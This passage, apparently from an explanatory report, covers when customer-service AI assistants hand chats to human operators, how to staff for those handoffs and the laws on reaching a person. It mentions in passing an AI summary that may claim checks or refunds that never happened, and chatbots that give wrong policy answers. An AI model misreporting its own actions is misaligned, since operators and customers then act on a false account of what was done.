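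Earlier takeovers wouldn't eliminate all the dissatisfaction. Customers who dealt only with the AI gave much lower ratings, but they didn't come back with the same problem any more often. The team thinks these customers disliked how the AI communicated.

### When asking for a person is only a signal

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant for a financial platform that does not hand a chat over to a person just because the user asks. On each turn, a language model classifies the subject of the message and can signal that the user wants or needs a person. Ordinary code counts requests for a person and clarifying questions, and fixed rules decide whether to hand over. The code resets its record when the subject changes.

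Such a rule makes sense because a user may ask for a person before describing a problem that the AI could settle in one reply, and a message containing the word "agent" may be about something else. Fixed rules also behave the same way when the model changes, which matters if models differ as much as *Act or Escalate?* found.

The same rule can keep a user who needs a person from reaching one. Wu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds, so suppose the assistant hands over to an operator at the second request. A user writes that money disappeared after a transfer between two accounts and asks for a person. The code counts one request, and the assistant asks for details. The user adds that a withdrawal is still under review and asks for a person again. If the model classifies this as a new subject, the count starts over and the assistant doesn't hand over, even though a problem that spans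 two subjects is more likely to need an operator.

The published results wouldn't show this. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 sessions accurate, compared with 79.0% for the older system, but the team has not comprehensively labelled the assistant's handoff decisions. In a separate test of 200 sessions, reviewers used the service's own policy on when to answer, clarify or hand over. If that policy required the assistant to refuse a person, reviewers could mark the refusal as correct.

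A simple remedy is for the code to reset the count of clarifying questions when the subject changes, but keep counting requests for a person and honour a repeated request whatever the subject. This would be sensible even where the law gives users no right to speak to a person.

Some handoffs also fail to connect the user with a person, and *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test for this. A reply passes if it transfers the user, opens a ticket that a specialist will handle or promises that someone will make contact. It fails if it only gives a phone number, an email address or a general support link, because the user still has to start again. A service that counts such failures as handoffs will overstate how often its users reach a person.

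### What the operator needs to see

When the financial assistant hands over to an operator, the operator sees the user's current question, the necessary parts of the conversation, the AI's attempted reply and the evidence it found. The refund chat shows why each item matters.

The operator should see the question in the user's own words. "I paid 653, but the refund only arrived at 598" shows how much was missing, which a label such as "refund status" would omit. Wu and colleagues built an assistant that rewrites questions for its search, and they warn that machine translation into English may introduce errors. An operator who saw only the rewritten question could not notice such an error.

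The record should then list what the AI tried, including any clarifying questions and the user's replies, so that the user doesn't have to send the same screenshot twice. The list of actions should come from the system's log rather than the AI's own summary, because the summary can include a check or a refund that never happened.

The passages the AI found help the operator tell whether the search or the answer went wrong. In the financial assistant, the operator can see up to 50 entries from its list of common questions. For 544 past questions, the 50 candidates included the right entry 99.3% of the time, and the top ten after reranking included it 95.2% of the time. Showing those ten first would give the operator less to read while the user waits. But the right entry will be missing more often in real handoffs, because failed searches cause many handoffs.

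The AI's last answer matters because the user has already read it. The Taobao worker had to contradict the AI's statement that there was no issue with the refund. An operator who doesn't know what the AI said may give the right answer but leave the customer with two conflicting ones.

The operator's first step depends on the reason for the handoff. If the AI lacked authority, the operator has to make a decision. If the user was upset, repeating the AI's questions is a bad way to begin. The description of the financial assistant's screen does not include a reason, although the code that triggers the handoff could supply one.

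Shahid and colleagues propose a common format for such records. Their protocol, CHAP, records handoffs, an AI's decisions to abstain and escalations as separate events in a log that software can add to but not delete from. In ordinary chat records, an AI that declined to answer may look the same as one that timed out. CHAP also records what an operator changed in an AI's answer and why. The June 2026 version is a draft with two working implementations that pass the same tests. Those tests show that different programs can exchange the records, but don't measure whether operators work faster or make fewer mistakes with them.

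### Transcript, summary or nothing

An operator could receive the full conversation, an AI-written summary, or nothing. No published experiment appears to have compared all three in live chat for handling time, repeated questions and errors, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Giving the operator no information about the conversation is the easiest option to reject, because the user must then explain everything again. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends giving the operator a complete, readable summary so that users never have to repeat themselves, though this is design advice and not a test result.

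Whether an operator taking over a chat should get a transcript or a summary depends partly on the chat's length. In the Alibaba experiment, the average chat contained about 200 words from the service side, which an operator can read in roughly a minute. A summary saves little time there, even for workers with three chats open at once, but it would save more in a long technical case.

A summary can also pass on the AI's mistake. "Refund checked, no issue found" would accurately summarize what the Taobao AI said, but it would point the operator away from the missing fee. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce such errors. Participants in a simulated workplace wrote a report for whoever would take over their unfinished task. One system gave a language model the report and the computer's log and asked for a summary.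 Another broke both sources into separate facts, matched them, marked any conflicts and then had a model write the summary. The two kinds of summary preserved a similar amount of useful information, but the second contained substantially less misinformation.

The experiment covered only 13 unfinished tasks, and nobody used the summaries to finish a task. But the method suits the refund chat well. It would produce something like "The customer reports 55 missing; the log shows a completed refund of 598", which leaves the disagreement visible. A service could put a few lines like these above the full transcript, each linked to its source message or log entry.

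### Why people avoid a chatbot that stands before the queue

Some users try to skip the AI because they expect a handoff anyway. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about their recent contacts with customer service. Chatbots resolved 34–42% of their requests and live agents resolved 79–87%, although most chatbot users got through within a minute.

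The team then ran experiments in which people chose between queuing for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and going straight to a chatbot. If the chatbot failed, they had to queue for the agent after all. Suppose every stage takes 20 seconds, so the live agent route takes 40. A chatbot that succeeds half the time takes the same on average, 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds. If it succeeds three times in four, it takes 30 seconds and is the better choice. Participants had to sit through some of the routes they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

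Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the chatbot's route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. One group saw the routes without labels or uncertainty, so for them the chatbot's route was just a route with two service stages. They picked it an average of 4.47 times when the stages were short and 4.32 times when they were twice as long, so people disliked the transfer itself. People chose this route even less often when the second stage was uncertain. Calling the first stage a chatbot made a significant difference only when the stages were longer. When both routes had the same stages and the same chance of failure, 51 of 100 people chose the one that began with a chatbot.

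This suggests that many people who avoid chatbots object more to the risk of having to start again than to talking to a machine. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version, calls this gatekeeper aversion. The aversion may be stronger in real services, because the participants pressed keys and waited, with no problem to explain, so a transfer never forced them to repeat themselves.

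Two inexpensive changes increased use of the chatbot. Showing the average total time for each route raised it by up to 20 percentage points when the times were longer. When the times were shorter, people chose the chatbot more often if it admitted that it couldn't solve a problem instead of always proposing something. Kagan and colleagues also estimate that giving people a faster route to an agent after the chatbot fails would reduce staffing costs.

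### Telling users that people are involved

Facebook M's workers reportedly took over without telling anyone. *Agentic Metacognition* recommends telling users that a handoff is happening and why. The closest experimental evidence is about a slightly different announcement, that employees were working behind a chatbot. In a randomised field experiment, which they repeated online, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023, *More Than a Bot?*) told some customers this before or during the chat and told others nothing.

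Customers who knew that employees were involved wrote more as they would to a person, partly to make a good impression. The chatbot could handle fewer of these messages, so employees had more work. The extra work probably arose because the chatbots struggled with conversational language, which current language models should handle much better. The result is therefore a weak reason to hide employees' involvement from customers today. It also doesn't show how users react to being told at the moment of transfer, when they may simply be relieved.

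### Giving the conversation back to the AI

An operator who has settled the difficult part may want the AI to finish the chat. Liu and colleagues listed this reverse handoff as future work in 2020, and there still seem to be no experiments on it. At Alibaba, workers who took over a chat had to complete it themselves.

Handing a conversation from a human back to a bot can fail. When patients sent the hospital number that an expert had requested, CataractBot took the conversation back without knowing what the expert had asked. ByteDance's Vigil avoids part of this problem because it reads what the human analyst writes.

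The AI needs a handoff record too, covering what the operator found, what they promised and which question is still open. The operator should choose when to return the chat to the AI, because a user who stops replying may only be looking for a document. If the user then asks for a person again, the request should go to the same operator where possible. Treating it as a first request would make the user answer the chatbot's questions again.

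## How many operators are needed, and how long users wait

ASHABot answers questions from Indian community health workers, known as ASHAs, and passes the ones it can't answer to their supervisors. Microsoft Research built it with Khushi Baby, a non-profit in Rajasthan, using the same software as CataractBot. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from May to August 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them.

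An ASHA asks a question on WhatsApp, by text or voice, and GPT-4 answers it from government training modules and other approved documents, without human review. If the documents contain no answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and asks several supervisors for help. The supervisors have 18 months of training and no professional degree, so the team didn't want to rely on any one of them. The bot waits until three agree, then writes a consensus answer and sends it to the ASHA.

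In 107 days, the ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the bot sent 264 of them (16%) to supervisors. It prompted supervisors 6,915 times to take a question, and they accepted 1,491 times. The supervisors reached consensus on only 19 questions, after 59 hours on average. By then, the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

In theory, the service had enough supervisors. It handed over about two and a half questions a day to them, so each supervisor would have had to reply once every other day for every question to get three replies.

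### Why the supervisors didn't answer

Answering was extra work, and most supervisors saw no financial or other reward for it. Supervisors sent 38% of their messages before their working day began, and were most active during the lunch break. The bot sent each of them more than four prompts a day, which works out to 26 prompts per question. There were only 15 supervisors, so some must have received the same question more than once. One complained of "so many silly questions". The bot may have suggested some of these, since 59% of the ASHAs' questions were its suggestions.

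Supervisors also feared that their replies would count against them. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. Most ignored questions they couldn't answer, so the bot couldn't detect whether a supervisor didn't know the answer or was busy. Others didn't reply because the question left out a detail they needed, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and they had no way to ask the ASHA.

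The rule of three made matters worse. Each question got 2.28 replies on average. If all 15 supervisors had been equally likely to reply, independently of one another, about 92% of questions would have received at least one reply and 40% at least three. The supervisors were not equally active, and one sent 244 of the 788 messages. Even so, only 7% of questions reached consensus, which suggests many failed because the replies disagreed or didn't address the question.

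The rule also made each answer wait for the slowest of three people. A supervisor took 30.75 hours on average to reply. If reply times followed the exponential distribution, which many queueing models assume, the slowest of three would take 30.75 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 56 hours on average. The real times varied more than this distribution predicts, so the close match with 59 hours is partly luck.

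The team had good reason for caution, since one supervisor backed an ASHA who wrongly doubted the bot's advice on iron tablets. But if each supervisor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right only about 90% of the time. That is a small gain if more than nine in ten questions go unanswered as a result. A service could keep the rule for questions about dosage and, for the rest, accept one reply labelled as a single supervisor's view.

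Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting what each expert has to answer each day, and letting users rephrase an unclear question before it goes to anyone. They also point to earlier health chatbots that paid their experts, but say it is unclear whether such payments can last.

### Workload and the Erlang C formula

When operators do take questions as soon as they are free, a service can estimate how many it needs. The starting point is the workload:

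A = λ × t

The workload is λt, where λ is the number of questions reaching operators each hour and t is the average time, in hours, an operator spends on one. If 200 questions arrive each hour and each takes 6 minutes (0.1 hours), the workload is 200 × 0.1 = 20, enough to keep 20 operators busy all the time.

Exactly 20 operators wouldn't be enough. Questions arrive at irregular intervals, and time that an operator spends idle in a quiet spell is no help in the next busy one. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives the chance that a user has to wait when there are N operators:

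P(wait) = W / (S + W)

W = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

The sign "!" means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 4! is 24. S covers the situations in which at least one operator is free, and W covers those in which all are busy. The average wait, including users who don't wait at all, is:

mean wait = P(wait) × t / (N − A)

With 22 operators and a workload of 20, about 57% of users have to wait, and the mean wait is 1.7 minutes.

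Suppose that 160 of the 200 questions are routine and take 4 minutes each, while the other 40 are hard and take 14. An AI settles 136 of the routine questions but only 4 of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The remaining 60 questions take an average of 10 minutes each, so the workload falls by only half, to 10, although the number of questions falls by 70%. With twelve operators, the mean wait is about 2.2 minutes.

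About 55% of users get an operator immediately. The others wait 5 minutes on average, and 6% of all users wait more than 10 minutes.

Small changes in staffing or the AI's performance also have a large effect on the wait. If the AI settles only 60% of questions and the rest still take 10 minutes each, the workload becomes 13.3. Twelve operators can finish 72 questions an hour, but 80 reach them.

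| Operators | Mean wait if the AI settles 70% | Mean wait if the AI settles 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.8 minutes | Queue keeps growing |
| 12 | 2.2 minutes | Queue keeps growing |
| 14 | 0.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 16 | 0.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

A fall in the AI's share from 70% to 60% adds a third to the operators' work. The effect is larger in services that automate more, where a fall from 90% to 80% would double the work.

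Small teams also need proportionally more spare staff. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, a 2026 paper, describes the square-root rule, which dates to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. In its usual form, the rule sets the number of operators at the workload plus a multiple of the workload's square root. A team with a workload of 10 and two spare operators is about as likely to keep users waiting as a team with a workload of 100 and six spare. Automation shrinks the team, so each remaining operator has to be idle for a larger share of the day to keep waits short.

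### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that operators are interchangeable, handle one question at a time and never take breaks. If leave, training and breaks take up 30% of paid time, a service needs about 17 employees to keep 12 available.

Unlike a telephone operator, a chat operator can handle several conversations at once. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found that workers had about three chats open at a time. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, but the worker had it on screen for only 248 seconds. A planner who used 462 seconds as the handling time would hire far too many people.

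The formula also assumes a particular spread of handling times. If a few questions take hours, waits are longer than it predicts. A common approximation multiplies the wait by (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their average. Erlang C assumes v = 1. At v = 2, the 2.2-minute wait becomes about 5.6 minutes.

Users who return with the same problem also add to the queue. In the Alibaba data, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. If every contact had that chance of leading to another, each problem would produce 1.75 contacts on average. An AI that closes chats without solving the problem can therefore appear to reduce the operators' work today while increasing it later in the week.

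Handling time also depends on how responsible operators feel for mistakes. In the model in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, doctors either confirm the AI's suggestion quickly or make their own diagnosis, depending on who is liable for errors. A hospital that makes doctors fully answerable for the AI's drafts should expect slower checks and plan for more doctors.

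These calculations also mean that a service has to choose its handoff threshold and its staffing together. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, makes this point by treating handoffs as an Erlang C queue. If no operator can review an AI's proposed action within the allowed time, the software treats the action as refused. A question-answering service could similarly tell the user that it has no reliable answer yet and when a person will reply.

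*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) gives a condition for services with several types of question. The operator time needed for each type is its arrivals multiplied by the share the AI leaves unsettled and by the time an operator needs per question. The total across all types must not exceed the available operator time. In the example, routine questions take 96 minutes of operator time each hour and hard ones take 504. Improving the AI on hard questions therefore saves the most work, at 14 minutes for each additional question it settles.

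In their model, the service can also give the AI more computing to raise its chance of success, and it has to learn how well this works for each type. Their method sets the amount of computing partly by the length of the human queue. They prove that its total excess cost, compared with a service with full information from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions therefore produce roughly ten times the excess, so the excess per question falls. They tested the method only on simulated data, and they assume that success rises in proportion to computing, which isn't true when the documents don't contain the answer, such as a release date that nobody wrote down.

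### Why AI failures arrive together

Failures that affect many users at once are harder to staff for than random variation. Two operators may misunderstand different things, but every user of an AI assistant depends on the same model and documents. If a benefit rule changes overnight and the knowledge base lacks the new rule, the AI fails everyone who asks about it, and the change gives more people a reason to ask.

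Suppose 60 extra questions arrive each hour and the AI can't settle any of them. Total demand rises by 30%, from 200 to 260 questions an hour, but the number reaching operators doubles from 60 to 120. Twelve operators finish 72 an hour, so the queue grows by 48 an hour. After eight hours, 384 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than five working hours. When demand returns to normal the next day, the operators shorten the queue by only 12 an hour, so clearing it takes another 32 working hours.

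If the AI confidently gives the old rule instead of abstaining, the surge comes later. Operators notice nothing until users come back with refused claims.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service whose AI sometimes becomes unreliable. They limit the risk the AI may take alone, so some questions have to go to a person. If the average number of these questions exceeds what the operators can handle, no handoff rule can both meet the limit and keep the queue from growing without end. The service then has to hire more operators or turn some questions away.

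Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee short waits. If one day in ten is as bad as the one above, operators receive an average of 66 questions an hour and can handle 72. The service is stable in the long run, but users wait for hours after each policy change.

In the model, how much a handoff delays other users depends on the queue. One extra handoff at the start of the bad day makes the queue one person longer until it clears 40 working hours later. This adds about 40 hours of waiting in total, shared among everyone behind it. The basic threshold rule leaves out this effect because it assigns a fixed penalty to each operator's answer.

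Wang and Rachev prove that the best rule for handing questions to operators hands over fewer as the queue grows. When the AI becomes less reliable, the best rule hands over more at any queue length, if the cost of errors rises by more than the cost of operators' time. If a policy change both lengthens the queue and makes the AI less reliable, these two adjustments oppose each other. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, and the people running a real service may not know that its AI has become unreliable until users complain.

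### Reserves, callbacks and on-call experts

Permanently employing enough operators for the one busy day in ten would be expensive. Handling 120 questions an hour at 10 minutes each takes more than 20 operators, and about half of them would be idle on the other nine days.

On-call staff cost less because they do other work until the queue reaches a set length. If ten of them join the twelve operators an hour into the surge, the queue stops growing at 48 people and clears in about four hours. They need recent practice, so a service could give them a few questions each week. It would also have to pay them for being available, unlike ASHABot's supervisors, who were in effect on call without pay.

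With a callback, the user doesn't have to wait in a chat window, and operators can answer during quieter hours. Callbacks don't reduce the work, though, and if operators have spare capacity for only 12 questions an hour, callbacks will run days late. Callbacks therefore suit questions that can wait. CataractBot's escalation to a second doctor after three hours has a similar limit, because that doctor also has patients to see.

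When a missing rule causes a surge, many people ask nearly the same question, so software can also group the questions and an expert can write one answer for the knowledge base. If that takes an hour and the AI can then answer new questions itself, the queue never grows much beyond 48. Most policy changes have an announced date, so the expert can often write the answer before anyone asks.

Planning tools can make surges harder to foresee. Carter (2026) reports in *Shared Queues Are Exposing Weaknesses in Human and AI Workforce Management* that most tools for planning contact-centre staff still assume that people do all the work. In a forecast based only on questions that reached operators, a fall in the AI's performance looks like an unexplained rise in demand. Forecasting total demand separately from the share the AI handles shows which of the two has changed.

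### What research on gatekeepers adds

First-line staff passed on hard cases long before services used chatbots. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) studied gatekeepers who diagnose a customer's problem and either try to solve it or refer the customer to a specialist. Gatekeepers are less likely to solve more complex problems, and the best referral rate depends on what gatekeepers and specialists cost.

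The same reasoning shows when an AI should attempt a question. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to answer a question, and a failed attempt by the AI adds 2 minutes because the operator has to read the chat and correct what the user now believes. Trying saves operator time on average if p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2, where p is the AI's chance of settling the question, so p must be above one in six. An AI with a 20% chance should therefore try if operator time is all that matters, but four in five users would go through a failed attempt before reaching an operator. The burden on those users, and the harm from wrong answers, can justify requiring a much higher chance of success.

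Shumsky and Pinker also asked how a firm should pay gatekeepers when it can't see how hard each problem was. Bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best result, and the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served. A company that buys an AI service has a similar problem. If it pays the supplier for every conversation that doesn't reach an operator, the supplier gains by keeping users away from operators.

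Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at work*, found that when midwives had more patients, they gave fewer epidurals in uncomplicated births and referred more cases to specialists. In a question-answering service, overloaded first-line operators might likewise escalate questions they could have answered, overloading the experts too.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, apply the gatekeeper model to AI chatbots. They calculate the profit from different combinations of chatbot training, staffing and rules for passing customers to an expert. In one scenario, the best design without a chatbot had three live agents who passed on every customer whose problem they couldn't solve at the first attempt. It earned 1.70 per period. The best designs with a chatbot, which settled around 30% of requests, compare as follows:

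| Live agents | What agents do after a failed first attempt | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pass the customer to an expert | 2.40 |
| 3 | Keep trying | 2.70 |
| 1 | Pass the customer to an expert | 2.76 |
| 2 | Keep trying | 2.82 |

The last three designs differ in profit by less than 5%, but customers would notice a large difference between one agent who passes them on and three who keep trying. A firm can therefore use the time a chatbot saves to improve its service at little cost. These figures come from invented parameters, and the model assumes that customers always get a correct answer in the end. It also assumes that chatbots can't pass on what the customer has said, though current systems can.

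The same team examined when a busy agent should stop trying to help a customer and pass them to an expert. With room for six waiting customers, a simple rule came close to the best possible profit. Under this rule, the agent passes a customer on after a failed first attempt if the waiting room is at least half full. This works only if the experts have time, which the team assumed in that test.

### What the remaining work is like

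In the worked example, each of the 22 original operators handled about nine questions an hour, two of them hard. Each of the 12 who remain handles five, three of them hard. Hard questions now take up 84% of the time operators spend on questions, up from 47%. The operators have more idle time than before, but fewer easy questions to recover on, and new recruits have fewer to learn from.

Evidence on workload from an experiment at Alibaba is more encouraging. Workers who supervised the AI also handled other chats without it. Those chats became about 2% shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher out of 5. The workers switched away from these chats less often, perhaps because the AI had taken over some of the others. But the AI was allowed to handle only about 6% of all chats, so the mix of work hardly changed, and we can infer little from the experiment about a service where the AI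 settles 70%.

A second study at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), examined an assistant that helps human agents diagnose problems and propose solutions. Agents responded faster, but the time they spent typing didn't change detectably, so they probably saved time working out what to say. Small savings like this can shorten waits considerably. If handling time in the example falls from 10 minutes to 9, the mean wait with twelve operators falls from 2.2 minutes to 0.8.

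The way operators are paid can discourage careful takeovers. Alibaba's remote gig workers earned a fixed amount per chat, adjusted for quality. Wang and colleagues report that, for chats open to the AI, workers earned the same whether the AI finished alone or they had to take over. A takeover meant more work for no extra pay, which gave workers little reason to persist with a difficult chat. But pay can't fully explain why they tried less hard with frustrated customers, since they put more effort into other takeovers that paid the same.

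Firms also have to decide whether some operators should only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice trouble earlier, but warn that they could lose their knowledge of ordinary customer problems and become exhausted from constantly dealing with angry people. Their experiment lasted 17 days and didn't measure either effect. Rotating operators between supervision and ordinary questions would reduce both risks and keep the benefit the mixed role brought to other chats.

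### Firms that cut staff and hired again

A manager who cuts operators by the share of questions the AI settles can cut too many. If the AI settles 70% of questions and the manager cuts the 22 operators by 70%, seven remain. They receive 60 questions an hour, which is enough work for ten operators, and can finish only 42.

Some firms have reversed their cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Associated Press, via KSL, October 2026) reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on an AI chatbot to cut costs. According to the staffing firm Robert Half, hiring managers who had restored jobs most often said that the technology needed more human oversight than expected, or that it couldn't replace knowledge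 of how the organisation worked.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. That figure combines regret with rehiring and isn't specific to customer support. Robert Half, a staffing firm, also earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in such findings. But firms have reasons to keep reversals quiet, so public cases may understate the number.

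Rehiring doesn't immediately restore the knowledge a firm lost, because new operators need time to learn the unwritten practices their predecessors knew. A firm can avoid this loss by leaving vacancies unfilled while it measures the remaining workload, and by waiting until the service has been through at least one surge before deciding how many operators it can do without.

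## What the law requires

Some laws limit how far a service can cut its operators. Others hold an organisation responsible for what its AI tells people, or require that people be able to oversee the AI. Few of these duties apply to every service, so an airline's assistant in California, a bank's in Ireland and a hospital's in India are under very different rules.

### California's right to ask for a person

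California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue that serve customers living in California.

During business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a person on every customer service channel, through ordinary words or a menu option. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep any single hold to 15 minutes and total waiting to an hour. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

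The time limit for reaching a person starts when the customer asks for one, even if the assistant replies with a clarifying question. The financial assistant described earlier, which counts requests before it hands over, could keep that rule in California only if customers still reached someone within the limit.

Enforcement is light. A business meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Customers can't sue under the law. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, which is little for a company of this size unless each failed request counts separately. The text is unclear on whether it does.

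The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. The law also exempts free services, and it exempts hospitals in nearly everything connected with care and billing, so a Californian hospital running its own CataractBot would have no duties to patients under AB 1609. An older state law, AB 3030, in force since January 2025, would still apply. If generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, the hospital must add a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.

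### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur announced the bill in January 2026, promising customers a person within five minutes, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker proposes guaranteed access to human customer service*. The first text only declared an intention to legislate. By March the bill contained the five-minute limit and a ten-minute cap on total hold time. An amendment on 14 April raised the limits to 15 minutes and an hour, and required only a good-faith effort.

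The difference greatly affects staffing. With the twelve operators in the earlier example, about 17% of users who need a person would wait longer than five minutes, and about 2% would wait longer than fifteen.

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service staff, sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) presents the union's argument that chatbots trap people in loops of scripted replies, that people who can't get help may lose money or go without care, and that businesses are replacing workers with tools that understand less. The union has an interest in those jobs, but its complaint has independent support. The committee cites research by the polling firm Ipsos in which 35% of respondents thought chatbots solved their problems effectively, which is close to the share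 of requests that chatbots had resolved in the survey by Kagan and colleagues.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the business coalition against the bill. CalChamber (2026) objected that the March version covered free services and customers who were temporarily out of the state, and seemed to force online companies to open phone lines. The coalition also argued that strict time limits would rush agents into mistakes and put customers' data at risk. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that a five-minute limit ignored ordinary swings in demand, which are one of the main reasons businesses use chatbots.

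The final law addresses most of this. It covers only paid services and uses account addresses to identify Californians. A business doesn't have to add any channel it didn't offer on 1 January 2027. A company that closed its phone line before that date wouldn't have to reopen it, although customers would still need some way to reach a person. The appointment option deals with swings in demand. Even on the surge day described earlier, twelve operators could have offered everyone a time within a business day.

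The bill addresses the objection about rushed agents less directly. The April version had an exception for cases where time pressure on staff might lead to fraud or financial harm. The final text drops that exception and relies on the appointment to relieve the pressure.

The law leaves out some customer protections that were in earlier versions of the bill. The five-minute version would have required a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach an agent, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. The April version would have required businesses to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone.

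Fifteen minutes may also be longer than most customers will wait. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers. In it, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. A business could meet the limit every time and still have most people give up and go back to the chatbot.

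### What Europe's "right to a human" covers

In July 2026, Irish news outlets reported a similar right under EU rules. Hosford and Burne (2026), in *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human*, limit it to people buying financial products or services, and Anglo Celt's *New rules to strengthen consumer protection when buying financial products or services* (2026) specifies purchases online or by phone. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, wrote more broadly that shoppers would soon be able to speak to someone by phone, which sounds as if the right applied to any online shop. The finance minister, Simon Harris, was due to sign the measures on 3 July, according to The Irish Times' *Irish consumers buying financial products can insist on speaking to a human* (2026).

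Ireland's rules appear, from their subject and timing, to implement Directive (EU) 2023/2673 on financial contracts concluded at a distance. The EU adopted the directive in November 2023 and required member states to apply it from 19 June 2026, so Ireland was about two weeks late. If a bank or insurer uses online tools such as a chatbot to explain a contract, the consumer can ask for a person before agreeing to it. That person must use the same language as the pre-contract information.

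After the consumer has signed the contract, the right to deal with a person applies only "in justified cases". A new customer comparing savings accounts can therefore insist on a person, while an existing customer whose transfer is missing must show that the case is justified. Unlike AB 1609, the directive applies to small firms as well as large ones, but it sets no limit in minutes.

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* also cites the Consumer Credit Directive. The directive's current version applies from 20 November 2026 and lets people ask for human review of a lender's automated assessment of whether they can repay.

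LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a European Commission review found shoppers have no general right, covering all sectors, to insist on dealing with a person. The Commission may address this in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which it had not proposed by mid-October 2026, according to *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a blog post by Unless, a company that sells support software.

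Shoppers have a right to contact the seller quickly and communicate efficiently. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German consumer association's claim that Amazon should have displayed a phone number. The court held that the law didn't require a phone line in every case. Online chat or a call-back could be enough if customers could find it easily and use it to communicate quickly and efficiently.

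The EU has since changed the wording that ruling relied on, though Unless presents the ruling as current law. Since May 2022, online sellers have had to give both a phone number and an email address. Contact must still be quick and efficient, and this now applies to every channel the seller provides.

An earlier judgment by the same court, from 2008, is more relevant to automated service. It concerned an online insurer that offered an enquiry form instead of a phone number and answered by email within 30 to 60 minutes. The court accepted the form, but said customers who lost internet access after making contact could ask for another way to communicate. Neither case involved an AI that writes its own answers, so it remains an open question whether a chatbot counts as efficient contact if customers cannot bypass it.

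Article 50 of the EU's AI Act separately requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It is easily mistaken for a right to speak to a person, but a user who is told that the adviser is software may still have no person to ask.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

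The best-known case about a wrong answer from a company's chatbot is Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a coupon for 200 Canadian dollars.

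Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called that a remarkable submission and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

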